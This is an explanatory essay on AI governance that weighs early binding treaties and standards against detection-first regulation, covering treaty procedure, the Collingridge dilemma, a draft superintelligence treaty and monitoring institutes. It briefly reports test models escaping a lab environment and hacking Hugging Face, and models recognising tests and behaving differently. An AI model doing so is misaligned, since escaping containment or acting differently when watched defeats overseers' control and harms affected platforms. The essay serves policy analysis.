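# International rules and early detection in AI governance: timing, sequence and trade-offs

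## What treaties, standards and early detection are

AI governance consists of the laws, agreements, standards and company practices meant to steer how artificial intelligence is built and used. Two activities make up much of it. Governments and standards bodies write rules, some of them international. Researchers, companies and public institutes look for signs that AI systems are becoming dangerous before anyone is seriously harmed. International rules usually take years to agree and apply, while AI systems can gain new abilities within months. People who accept this still disagree about which activity should come first.

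UN Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "do not wait" when he launched a scientific report on AI in July 2026 (UN News, 2026). The opposing concern is that a rule written before anyone understands a danger may miss it, and that bad rules are hard to remove.

### How a treaty comes about

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law, whatever its title. Conventions, charters and protocols can all be treaties, and the choice of name normally has no overriding legal effect, according to the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide* (1999).

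Treaty-making starts with a mandate, in which a group of states or an organisation such as the UN decides to hold negotiations and sets their subject and forum. Delegates then negotiate a text. Adoption ends this stage and fixes the text's form and content. An international organisation usually adopts a treaty by resolution. A conference called for the purpose needs a two-thirds majority of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses another rule.

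Before states sign a treaty, its text binds nobody. If the treaty requires ratification, signing shows that a state is willing to continue the process, and obliges it only to refrain, in good faith, from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. The state consents to the treaty's duties when it ratifies. The interval between signing and ratifying gives a government time to win approval at home and pass the necessary laws. States that never signed can usually join later by accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification.

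A treaty among many states commonly enters into force only after a fixed number have ratified it. Some treaties also require ratification by states of a particular category, or a further waiting period. Once in force, a treaty binds only the states that have consented to it. For AI, which states consent matters more than how many. In 2025 the United States held 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters and China held 15%, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a UN body. A treaty without either country would miss much of what it was meant to govern.

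The last stage is national implementation. Treaties place duties on states, and these duties affect an AI company only when a government writes them into domestic law and gives some authority the power to check compliance and punish violations.

To act sooner, states can agree to apply a treaty provisionally before it enters into force. They can also begin with a framework convention, which sets general duties and a forum, and leave the detailed duties to later agreements called protocols. The United Nations Treaty Collection describes this as a simpler and faster way of making treaties. Unless a treaty provides its own amendment procedure, changing it takes the same formalities as making it, so a text that describes today's technology in detail may have to go through most of the treaty-making process again.

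### How a technical standard comes about

A technical standard is a document that sets out an agreed, repeatable way of doing something, such as testing a toy for safety or managing the risks of software. Engineers and firms mostly use standards voluntarily, but in Europe standards can carry legal weight. CEN and CENELEC's *European Standards* sets out the European procedure, which is a useful model. CEN and CENELEC are two of the three European standards organisations, and their members are the national standards bodies of 34 countries.

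Anyone may propose a standard, but most proposals come from the national members and some from the European Commission. If enough members want to take part, a technical committee takes on the work and the national bodies stop their own projects on the same subject (a "standstill"). Experts then draft the text by consensus. The draft goes to public enquiry, during which manufacturers, authorities and consumers can comment and the members cast a weighted vote. If the members approve the draft unanimously, it goes straight to publication. Otherwise the committee revises it and the members vote again, in what CEN and CENELEC call the Formal Vote. After publication, every member must adopt the standard nationally and withdraw any national standards that conflict with it.

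The standstill prevents 34 countries from each writing their own incompatible standard. It also means that when a European draft is slow, national standards bodies cannot issue their own in the meantime.

The Commission can ask for a harmonised standard in support of an EU law. The standard gains legal weight once the EU has officially published a reference to it, and products that follow it then benefit from a legal presumption of conformity. The EU's AI Act relies on this arrangement, so delays to the standards also delay clarity about how to comply. CEN's *Improving the EN Development Process* describes some measures planned for early 2027 to reduce delays. Under these measures, drafting may begin while members are still voting on whether to accept a project, and a draft that passes its enquiry without technical changes may skip the Formal Vote.

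### What early detection consists of

Early detection means finding signs of a danger before it causes serious harm. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, testers set an AI system tasks to learn whether it can do something that could cause serious harm, such as helping to make a weapon. Monitoring tracks how a system behaves after release. Incident reporting collects failures and near misses, as the OECD and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology do in their databases, so that people can spot patterns. Forecasting uses trends and expert judgement to estimate what future systems will be able to do, and when.

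These methods give warning at different times. A forecast or an evaluation can come before any damage, whereas an incident report requires something to have gone wrong already, if only on a small scale. Any of them works as a warning only if someone in a position to act accepts it as one, and the results are often hard to interpret. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models after tests could no longer rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science that grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain. The companies acted even though the tests had not shown that the danger existed.

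### The Collingridge dilemma and the pacing problem

The choice between early rules and better knowledge is older than modern AI. Its best-known statement is in David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Collingridge argued that while a technology is young, society can still change its course, but nobody knows enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. Once the effects are clear, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

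The dilemma combines a problem of knowledge with a problem of power. Collingridge called the problem of power entrenchment: firms, habits and other technologies come to depend on the new technology, and the people who depend on it resist changing it. The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* gives the example of polluting cars, millions of which were on the road before anyone began to clean them up. Some AI models present a harder case than cars because control can be lost entirely, rather than just becoming slow and expensive. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the trained numbers that make it work, anyone can download and alter the model, and nobody can recall it.

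Collingridge proposed remedies for the dilemma, but Genus and Stirling stress that most people who cite it pass over them. He wanted societies to keep several technical options open, to prefer many small installations to a few huge ones, and to favour decisions whose mistakes would show up quickly and cost little to correct. He saw long lead times, large capital requirements and specialised infrastructure as warning signs. Frontier AI models, the most capable at a given time, fit that description rather well, since only a handful of organisations can afford the computing power to train them.

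Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, doubt three assumptions behind the dilemma. The first is that "early" and "late" are distinct, though Collingridge is vague about both. The other two concern knowledge and who has the power to steer technology. They argue that much research now serves a practical purpose from the outset, so people can debate that purpose early without predicting every consequence.

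The historical reply is stronger. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, industrial democracies have managed many technological risks well over about forty years, largely because new technologies often cause harm in familiar ways. A new engine, for example, may produce exhaust whose chemistry is already known. Regulation lagged in these cases and then caught up, but catching up succeeds only where the delay does not lead to sudden collapse or irreversible damage. The same article identifies cases that go worse, which involve newly discovered mechanisms of harm, risks that depend on how people respond to an innovation, and capabilities that are diffuse and poorly defined. General-purpose AI seems to belong mostly with these harder cases, though some of its risks are familiar, since a pathogen spreads in the same way whether or not AI helped to design it.

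The pacing problem is the narrower idea that technology tends to change faster than the rules made for it. Amin, Zinaida and Ali (2026), in *The Moral Check*, trace it to Collingridge and to Marchant and colleagues in 2011. The two ideas are often discussed together, but one problem can exist without the other. A parliament that could pass a law overnight would have no pacing problem, but it would still not know what the law should forbid.

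The speed of AI development is easy to document. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that the best score on FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026, and that the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete has doubled every four to seven months. The panel also compares ChatGPT, which reached 100 million users in two months, with the World Wide Web, which took roughly 15 years to reach a billion. That comparison is loose because the second milestone is ten times the first. All of these figures measure ability or use rather than how fast danger grows, which is harder to measure.

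### The evidence dilemma

Recent reports on AI call the choice between acting on thin evidence and waiting for evidence that may come too late the "evidence dilemma". As Bengio and colleagues describe it, policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work or that do harm, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Collingridge feared that technologies would become too settled to change, and the same can happen to rules.

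The UN panel's version of the dilemma leans the other way, toward acting early. The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025, with 40 scientists who serve in a personal capacity. Its *Preliminary Report* came out on 1 July 2026, days before a meeting of governments in Geneva. The panel writes that policymakers need evidence for consequential decisions, but that by the time the evidence exists it may be too late to decide. This statement leaves out the risks of acting too soon. At the launch, Guterres went further and urged leaders to act "without delay" (United Nations, 2026). That is a political conclusion, and the panel's mandate does not allow it to prescribe policy. The dilemma alone is no stronger a reason to act early than to wait.

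The panel judges the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable", though its own account gives more support to "serious". Developers design most of the safety tests and choose most of the results that governments see, and models may recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. The panel's remedies are more realistic tests, methods for looking inside models, and monitoring after release, but it identifies an obstacle to each. Too few organisations have invested in the tests, outsiders lack the access they would need to look inside models, and there is no common standard for studying usage while protecting privacy.

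There is also little evidence about how well governance rules work. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI counts more than 40 types of governance instrument and finds that their real-world effects are rarely measured. Governments are therefore unsure which rules would reduce the dangers of AI, as well as how large those dangers are. Waiting for better detection helps them estimate the dangers but does little to show which rules work, since that can mostly be learned only by trying rules out.

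These two reports are not independent evidence, since Yoshua Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the panel behind the other, and the panel cites the earlier report. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) also object that the panel leaves unclear how it secures its independence. The panel's mandate excludes military AI, where one might expect states to want treaties.

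### When a rule arrives in time

Three quantities make the dispute easier to test.

- The warning time, W, runs from a recognised alarm to the harm it warns of.
- The response time, R, runs from the alarm to a rule that is in force and obeyed, if nobody has done any work beforehand.
- Advance work, P, is the part of R that earlier drafting, negotiation or institution-building saves.

A rule arrives in time only if

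R − P ≤ W.

In a hypothetical case, testers warn that AI systems will soon be able to shut down a regional power grid, and the first such attack comes 18 months later, so W is 18. An international rule would take 60 months without earlier preparation, so R is 60. But states had agreed on definitions and set up an inspectorate some years earlier, which saves 30 months, so P is 30. The rule therefore takes R − P = 30 months and arrives a year after the attack.

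Any of four changes could make up those twelve months. States could make rules faster, bringing R down to 48. Testers could raise the alarm a year earlier, which lifts W to 30. Governments could have done more advance work, raising P to 42. Or developers could slow down, by choice or under compulsion, so that the dangerous ability appears a year later, which also lifts W to 30 by delaying the harm. These are the only ways to meet the condition, although a society can also prepare to absorb the damage when a rule comes late.

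The arithmetic simplifies the real situation. Governments have to guess W, because nobody knows it until the harm has happened. The quantities are also not independent. A frightening alarm may speed up negotiations, and advance work saves no time if it addresses the wrong danger. Sometimes the deadline falls before the harm. A rule against publishing model weights, for example, is useless once the weights have been published, even if the first misuse is a year away. A rule that is ready in time can still be a bad one, or respond to a false alarm.

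Four views on what to do differ in their priorities. Supporters of binding rules first want nearly all the preparation for a response done before any warning, so that even a short warning is enough. Those who would detect first work on lengthening the warning time and learning what a rule should forbid. A third view holds that states conclude serious agreements only after a crisis, and it relies on the shock of a first harm to shorten the response time before the next. The fourth would negotiate duties now but have them take effect only when a measurable event or threshold, agreed in advance, is detected.

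## The case for binding rules before the danger is visible

People who want binding rules first mostly agree that nobody can foresee what AI systems will do next, and they see this as a reason to act early. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who heads the French Center for AI Safety, launched a campaign for international limits on AI in September 2025. He said its goal was "not to react after a major incident occurs" but to prevent irreversible harm (HOLO, *Global Call for AI Red Lines to End Big Tech Impunity*, 2025).

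The argument rests on four premises:

1. Some harms from AI would be irreversible, so nobody could learn from the first one and do better next time.
2. An alarm may come too late for negotiators to respond, or may never come.
3. States bargain more easily while none of them knows which would gain from having no rules.
4. Governments already know enough to write a rule that would prevent the harm.

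The conclusion depends on the premise about knowledge, which supporters seldom state. If the warning time W may be zero, the condition R − P ≤ W holds only when P equals R, so the rule must be in force and obeyed, not just drafted, before any alarm.

### How well the premises hold up

The worst case, human extinction, is irreversible by definition, so the dispute is about how likely it is. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, start from estimates of around 10%. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, supposing that AI outperforms humans at every task. These are opinions, and people who build a technology are not necessarily good at forecasting its effects. But the premise can hold even if the probability is much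 lower. Scher and colleagues note that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

The same premise limits what the argument can justify. Scher and colleagues think that humanity would probably survive mass unemployment, AI propaganda or even AI-assisted wars, and that bans are usually a poor way to handle dangerous technologies. Early binding rules on deepfakes would therefore need a different argument.

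In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its test models had escaped a lab environment, reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as Gold (2026) reported in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, so in this case an alarm did come before a catastrophe. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, treated the incident as an alarm. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worried that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet. If that estimate is anywhere near right, W is under a year, and hardly any treaty that starts from nothing could be in force by then. The premise about late alarms therefore seems too strong in suggesting that no alarm will come, but it seems right that an alarm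 may leave too little time.

The premise about bargaining draws on an idea in political theory, that people who do not know how a rule will affect them have reason to choose a fair one. But states already know a good deal about how rules on AI would affect them, and the United States can see what it would give up. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones and notes that each side's incentives may depend sensitively on that gap.

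Talks on autonomous weapons have gone as one would expect if the leading states already know they are ahead. In November 2026, in the fourteenth year of discussion, states agreed only to spend two more years working on a possible accord. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and other leading developers of such weapons want fewer restrictions.

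A better version of the bargaining premise is that if nobody can control a superintelligent system, the country that builds one first gains nothing, so even the leading country has an interest in a rule. This works only on political leaders who believe such a system would be uncontrollable. A more practical reason for haste, which does not depend on ignorance, is that an agreement inspectors could verify today may be unverifiable in a few years if AI chips spread and governments build secret AI facilities, as Scher and colleagues expect.

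### A draft treaty on superintelligence

A draft text makes it easier to judge whether governments know enough to write a useful rule. Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in the United States wrote one, with commentary on each article. Under their draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that halts progress toward artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The halt might last decades, but people could keep using existing AI systems.

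The main limit is on the computation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The coalition would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers would need approval and have to accept monitoring. Runs below 10²² would be unrestricted. The ceiling is low, about a quarter of the computation used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. Scher and colleagues chose it because nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous abilities, and they consider a ceiling that is too high much worse than one that is too low.

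Verification depends mainly on hardware. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive and come through a concentrated supply chain. Intelligence and law-enforcement agencies would locate existing chips through supply records, electricity use and whistleblowers' reports, and track new ones as factories produce them. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility, where inspectors would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones.

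Controlling chips alone would not work for long. Scher and colleagues estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year as methods improve. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take less than 10²² after a little over four years, and a developer could then train it without telling anyone. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed about sevenfold, which is roughly what two years of ordinary progress would achieve. The draft therefore prohibits research that advances toward superintelligence or undermines the monitoring. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such research, few enough that interviews, whistleblowing and intelligence work could expose a secret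 project.

A common objection to early rules is that they may target the wrong thing, and a FLOP ceiling on training is a fair example. Developers have learned to improve results by letting a model compute for longer while it answers, which the ceiling does not cover. Scher and colleagues concede that their plan may rely too heavily on current ways of building AI, and that very different methods might need far less computation. They would therefore make the rule easy to change. The parties could revise the thresholds after the agreement takes effect, and a small executive council, at first only the United States and China, would govern the agreement so that few governments have to consent.

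That answer seems good for an outdated number, but weaker if the danger comes from a method nobody is watching. A rule broad enough to cover every method would restrict a lot of harmless research, and premature rules have other drawbacks. Still, Scher and colleagues argue against waiting and pausing later, because once someone has trained a dangerous model, a rule has to control every use of it as well as the training of other dangerous models, which requires more invasive inspection.

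Verification could also expose secrets, which Scher and colleagues list among the costs of their plan. In a small case from 2026, staff of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR described the access as unprecedented in its report, which appeared in German as uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. Anthropic nevertheless redacted much of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it might help other developers. METR published its conclusions freely, but it acknowledged that the public had to take them on trust more than was ideal. Anthropic had let METR in voluntarily, and American and Chinese inspectors would start with far less goodwill.

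Supporters can reply that states have accepted intrusive inspection before. Finke observes that parties to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect them to an unprecedented degree because they believed strongly in the danger of nuclear war. Scher and colleagues also want tamper-resistant devices on the chips so that inspectors need to visit less often. But these devices would protect only some of a company's secrets, because their draft also has inspectors confirm that medium-sized training runs use only approved methods, and training methods are among the things a company most wants to hide.

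Some readers will worry more about governments than about companies, since the plan centralises computing and tracks researchers. Scher and colleagues accept that a state could abuse these powers. They answer that without an agreement, one to ten people might control the most powerful technology ever built. That comparison helps their case only if superintelligence is otherwise likely to arrive soon.

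A country that broke the rules would face diplomacy and sanctions, then any other means the coalition chose to disrupt its work. Because the chips would still exist, a government that defected might get to superintelligence before anyone could stop it. Scher and colleagues accept that risk to keep today's AI available.

They do not expect anyone to adopt the agreement soon, and they propose building up to it in stages. The early stages would be transparency and confidence-building measures. Tighter restrictions would follow as political will grows, which is roughly how arms control developed. Early work such as a register of where the chips are would save negotiators time later, even if governments ended up wanting a different treaty.

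### How a halt would end

A government will hesitate to sign a halt without knowing how it ends. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the halt they propose once researchers have a years-long record of solving problems in alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) and agree that their methods work. Finke examines the question in more detail, assuming that the NATO states and China have agreed to cap training computation and must decide when to raise the cap.

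Past treaties offer little guidance on when to end binding rules. Finke examined agreements on arms and the environment, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention and the Paris Agreement, and found that none of them specifies conditions that would end the whole treaty. Their exit provisions deal mainly with a single state that wants to leave.

Finke wants the condition for raising the ceiling to track the real level of risk, even when companies spend money to satisfy it on paper. All parties should also be able to tell when the condition is met. States should keep some way out, and a precedent in earlier treaties would help. These requirements are hard to meet together. Everyone can verify that a date has passed, but AI may still be unsafe by then, and developers who expect the limits to lapse could spend the interval preparing to race. A council of experts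 might judge safety better, but governments could still disagree with its verdict, and some might refuse to sign a treaty that made the verdict binding.

The recommendation combines these approaches. The agreement would run for a fixed period, and at the start the parties would set up a new organisation to work out what conditions should apply afterwards. A state could withdraw earlier in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. Finke bases the notice period on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement is well behind, suddenly obtains enough chips to match the leaders, and starts building a data centre. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so a signatory that gave notice at once could still stay ahead.

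The four-month exit deals fairly well with the fear that early rules will stay in force after the reasons for them have gone, but it also weakens the rules. Finke assumes that no signatory can switch off another's chips, which leaves loss of reputation as the main reason for a great power to comply. The halt would therefore last about as long as each great power wanted it to. Scher and colleagues, who think even five years might be too short, are unlikely to be satisfied with that.

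### The call for red lines and what came of it

Segerie's campaign, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, asks for less than a halt. It urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on clear and verifiable limits that AI must never cross, with robust enforcement. Segerie argued that countries may be able to agree on what AI must never do even if they cannot agree on what they want from it. More than 200 prominent people signed the call, including former heads of state and Nobel laureates.

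With less than four weeks of 2026 left, governments have reached no such agreement, although they talk about AI far more than they used to. At the UN General Assembly in September, 128 of 194 speeches mentioned it, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). That month the Security Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, backed red lines and independent verification, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI 'red lines'* (2026).

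Finland and Norway went furthest toward an institution. In their Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, they ask UN members to explore creating a body that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. Exploring such a body is a much weaker commitment than agreeing on a prohibition. Asianet Newsable's *UN Chief Welcomes Call for Control of Frontier AI Models by Finland* (2026) lists 18 other countries whose leaders or senior officials endorsed the call, including Germany, Canada and Singapore but not the United States or China.

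President Trump explicitly refused, telling the Assembly that the United States would have nothing to do with a "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). The United States and China did agree on a narrow arrangement about AI incidents, with a hotline for reporting them. The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) reported that on 23 November UN Secretary-General Guterres asked for a multilateral framework on AI risk "within the next year". Even if governments do as he asks, they could finish almost a year after the campaign's deadline.

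The record of 2026 supports the objection that rivals will not sign, and this objection matters a great deal for this view. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next competitor would reach the same point in perhaps a couple of years. They reply that both governments would want a halt if they understood the danger, and could then bring in other countries with sanctions, security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure.

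The second half of that reply is plausible because the two countries hold so much of the world's AI computing power. The first half is a prediction about how leaders respond to evidence that has not come true so far. Trump spoke two months after the Hugging Face incident. Others conclude that states will accept serious limits only after a disaster.

### Slowing development so that rules can catch up

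Some people accept the argument about late alarms but want to slow AI development rather than stop it. This would lengthen the warning time, while an early treaty adds to the work done in advance.

The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) made this idea central to the debate in July. About 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed it, including OpenAI's chief scientist and several co-founders of Anthropic. The letter says that companies may be close to automating AI research, that capabilities could then advance faster than anyone can understand or control them, and that competition keeps each company and country from slowing down alone. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development, but it does not ask anyone to slow down yet.

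The request is modest, which helps explain why so many people signed the letter. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, Danny Sawyer of Google considers deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but he signed because he thinks a planned approach is better than a panicked one. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. The letter is therefore good evidence that insiders want the option of slowing down, though they might not agree on when to use it.

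Amodei went further in September by calling for a slowdown. He wrote that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of strong ones. He considered current models worth studying, and believed that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and that democratic governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Sam Altman of OpenAI supported the proposal and promised to give outside evaluators access too. Elon Musk endorsed it but thought that research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could hold back new capabilities from the public, according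 to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down*.

His second essay, at the end of November, outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and resident evaluators, and would set conditions for companies to meet before advancing further. It would also limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to build their successors. A model much stronger than the last could not help to develop the next one until a waiting period had passed, perhaps 60 to 90 days, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). People would study the model during that time. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that a qualified agency could extend the wait.

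None of this is a ban on AI. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build it first, its benefits are large, and he thinks companies can build it safely. By contrast, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules exist.

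Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait of its own. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research meant to make future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this hopelessly small. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of models lie between the takeoff of self-improvement and the level of capability he fears. Six waits of 14 days add up to 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days add up to 12 to 18 months, which is within the "year or two" that Amodei hopes to gain. These totals are upper limits, because a company's older models can keep helping with research during each wait. The legal wait might therefore provide a useful amount of time if there are many generations, but much less if the dangerous jump comes in one or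 two.

A slowdown could let Chinese developers catch up. According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than 6 to 12 months, so a delay of 12 to 18 months would use up that lead if Chinese developers kept their pace. Amodei would protect the lead by restricting exports of advanced chips to China and guarding against the theft of models. These measures may well slow Chinese developers, but they also make China less likely to cooperate. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's first proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance. Trump also rejected the slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

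Other critics doubt that regulators would know what to do with the time. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that scientists cannot reliably determine how dangerous a model will be, so approving models one by one could give official approval to continued risk-taking. This is an argument against any rule that relies on tests, and one reason some people prefer a flat prohibition. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objects from the opposite side. He says that Amodei gives no thought to who would restrain the regulators, and that rules for a few rich laboratories would let those laboratories write them.

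It also matters who is proposing the rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that the race is dangerous but notes that Anthropic was winning it, and was preparing to sell shares to the public, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed to set the pace. Amodei answers that nobody should trust large technology companies to regulate themselves and that Congress should pass a law. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI approves of much of what Amodei proposes, but points out that the only federal bill Anthropic had supported contained none of it and would have restricted the government's power to block dangerous models. He suggests testing Anthropic by writing the bill that Amodei's essay describes and seeing whether the company supports it.

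## The case for detecting first and regulating on evidence

An early treaty may restrict the wrong thing, because its drafters cannot know which abilities or methods will turn out to be dangerous. Supporters of detecting first want governments to test models, collect incident reports and learn what developers already know, then write restrictions based on that evidence.

"Detecting first" can mean building up monitoring while negotiating rules (the complementary version) or making no rules until monitoring has found a danger (the waiting version). Monitoring can lengthen the warning time W in either case. But governments that wait do no drafting or negotiating before a danger is found, so P stays near zero and W has to cover the whole response time. If an international rule takes 60 months, as in the power-grid example, testers would have to raise a recognised alarm five years before the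 first attack. Governments that negotiate while they monitor can manage with much less warning.

Arguments against particular AI rules often amount to a case for waiting for evidence before regulating, though few people describe their position that way. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects examples. Several Californian members of Congress opposed SB 1047, a state bill on future risks from advanced models, because they saw "little scientific evidence" that such models would cause mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024 and wrote that the state's approach must rest on empirical evidence. Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz wanted no new rules until people understand the marginal risks of AI, meaning the risks it adds to those of existing computer systems.

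### Why monitoring appeals

A government can start monitoring quickly, without waiting for other countries to agree. Germany's National Security Council decided in June 2026 to create an institute that will analyse the risks of advanced models. The American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had completed more than 40 model assessments by May 2026. By then every major American frontier developer had agreed to let it test models before release, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). In September, however, four cities were competing to host the German institute, and the government had yet to decide much of what would determine its usefulness, including what happens when its researchers find a serious risk, as Wählisch (2026) notes in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other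 Countries*.

Monitoring also seems worth having whatever policy comes later. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues are unsure whether slowing AI down would do more good than harm, but they want the US government to gain more insight into automated AI research and more capacity to respond to it. They chose measures that would have few downsides, or bring clear benefits, even if the feared risks proved unlikely. Supporters of an early treaty need the same capacity, because inspectors under the draft treaty on superintelligence would have to tell prohibited training runs from permitted ones. Governments can train those inspectors before anyone signs.

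Evidence can also stop lawmakers from fixing the wrong problem. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes how quickly the changes that weaken a FLOP ceiling on training advanced after Newsom's veto. Within months, they had gone far enough that a law from the summer of 2024 based only on training computation would soon have missed some of the models it was meant to cover.

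That supports adjustable rules, like those in the draft treaty, as much as it supports waiting. Bommasani and colleagues would let policymakers revise the numbers and, if necessary, replace the measure itself.

### The California report

Newsom asked for the report in the same month as his veto. Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Fei-Fei Li of Stanford led the work. The report came out on 17 June 2025 and takes no position on any particular bill. Most of its argument is against waiting, which may seem surprising given its origin.

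Bommasani and colleagues define evidence broadly, to include predictions, simulations, adversarial tests and comparisons with past technologies as well as observed harms. They point out that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict reliably that it would cause extensive harm.

The comparison slightly overstates the reliability of AI forecasting. Physicists can calculate what a nuclear weapon will do, whereas Bommasani and colleagues themselves describe the science of AI evaluation as immature. A prediction about an AI model therefore deserves less weight than one about a bomb. It still deserves some weight, because a government that ignores such predictions will learn of certain dangers only after people have been harmed.

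Since the evidence is thin, supporters of detecting first want policy to produce more of it, which they call "trust but verify". Developers would have to publish more about their safety practices and tests. Outside evaluators who probe models for weaknesses and employees who report problems would get legal protection. A system for reporting adverse events would collect harms that appear after release. Existing regulators could handle some of these harms without new powers.

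They also warn against missing early opportunities. The internet's designers made technical choices that persisted after the risks had become apparent. This is another example of Collingridge's problem of entrenchment, and it counts against the version of the argument that favours waiting.

The evidence changed quickly after the veto. In February 2025 OpenAI rated the risk from its technology as medium for cyberattacks, for model autonomy, and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic saw a substantial probability that its next model would need stronger safeguards, and in May it added them to Claude Opus 4. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed its early-warning threshold for help with serious cyberattacks. A legislator waiting for evidence would have had some within nine months, although all of it came from the developers themselves.

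The recommendations of Chayes, Cuéllar and colleagues for producing evidence informed the final provisions of SB 53, California's later law on frontier AI. The state had rejected an earlier bill for lack of evidence.

### Shared tests and shared warnings

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) is the nearest thing to an international monitoring system. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members renamed it after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, when Britain also became the coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States, but not China.

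The institutes have run joint tests of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, and are working on shared methods. Without shared methods, two institutes can test the same model and get different results because they give it different amounts of computation or score its answers differently. A warning from one would then do little to convince the other's government.

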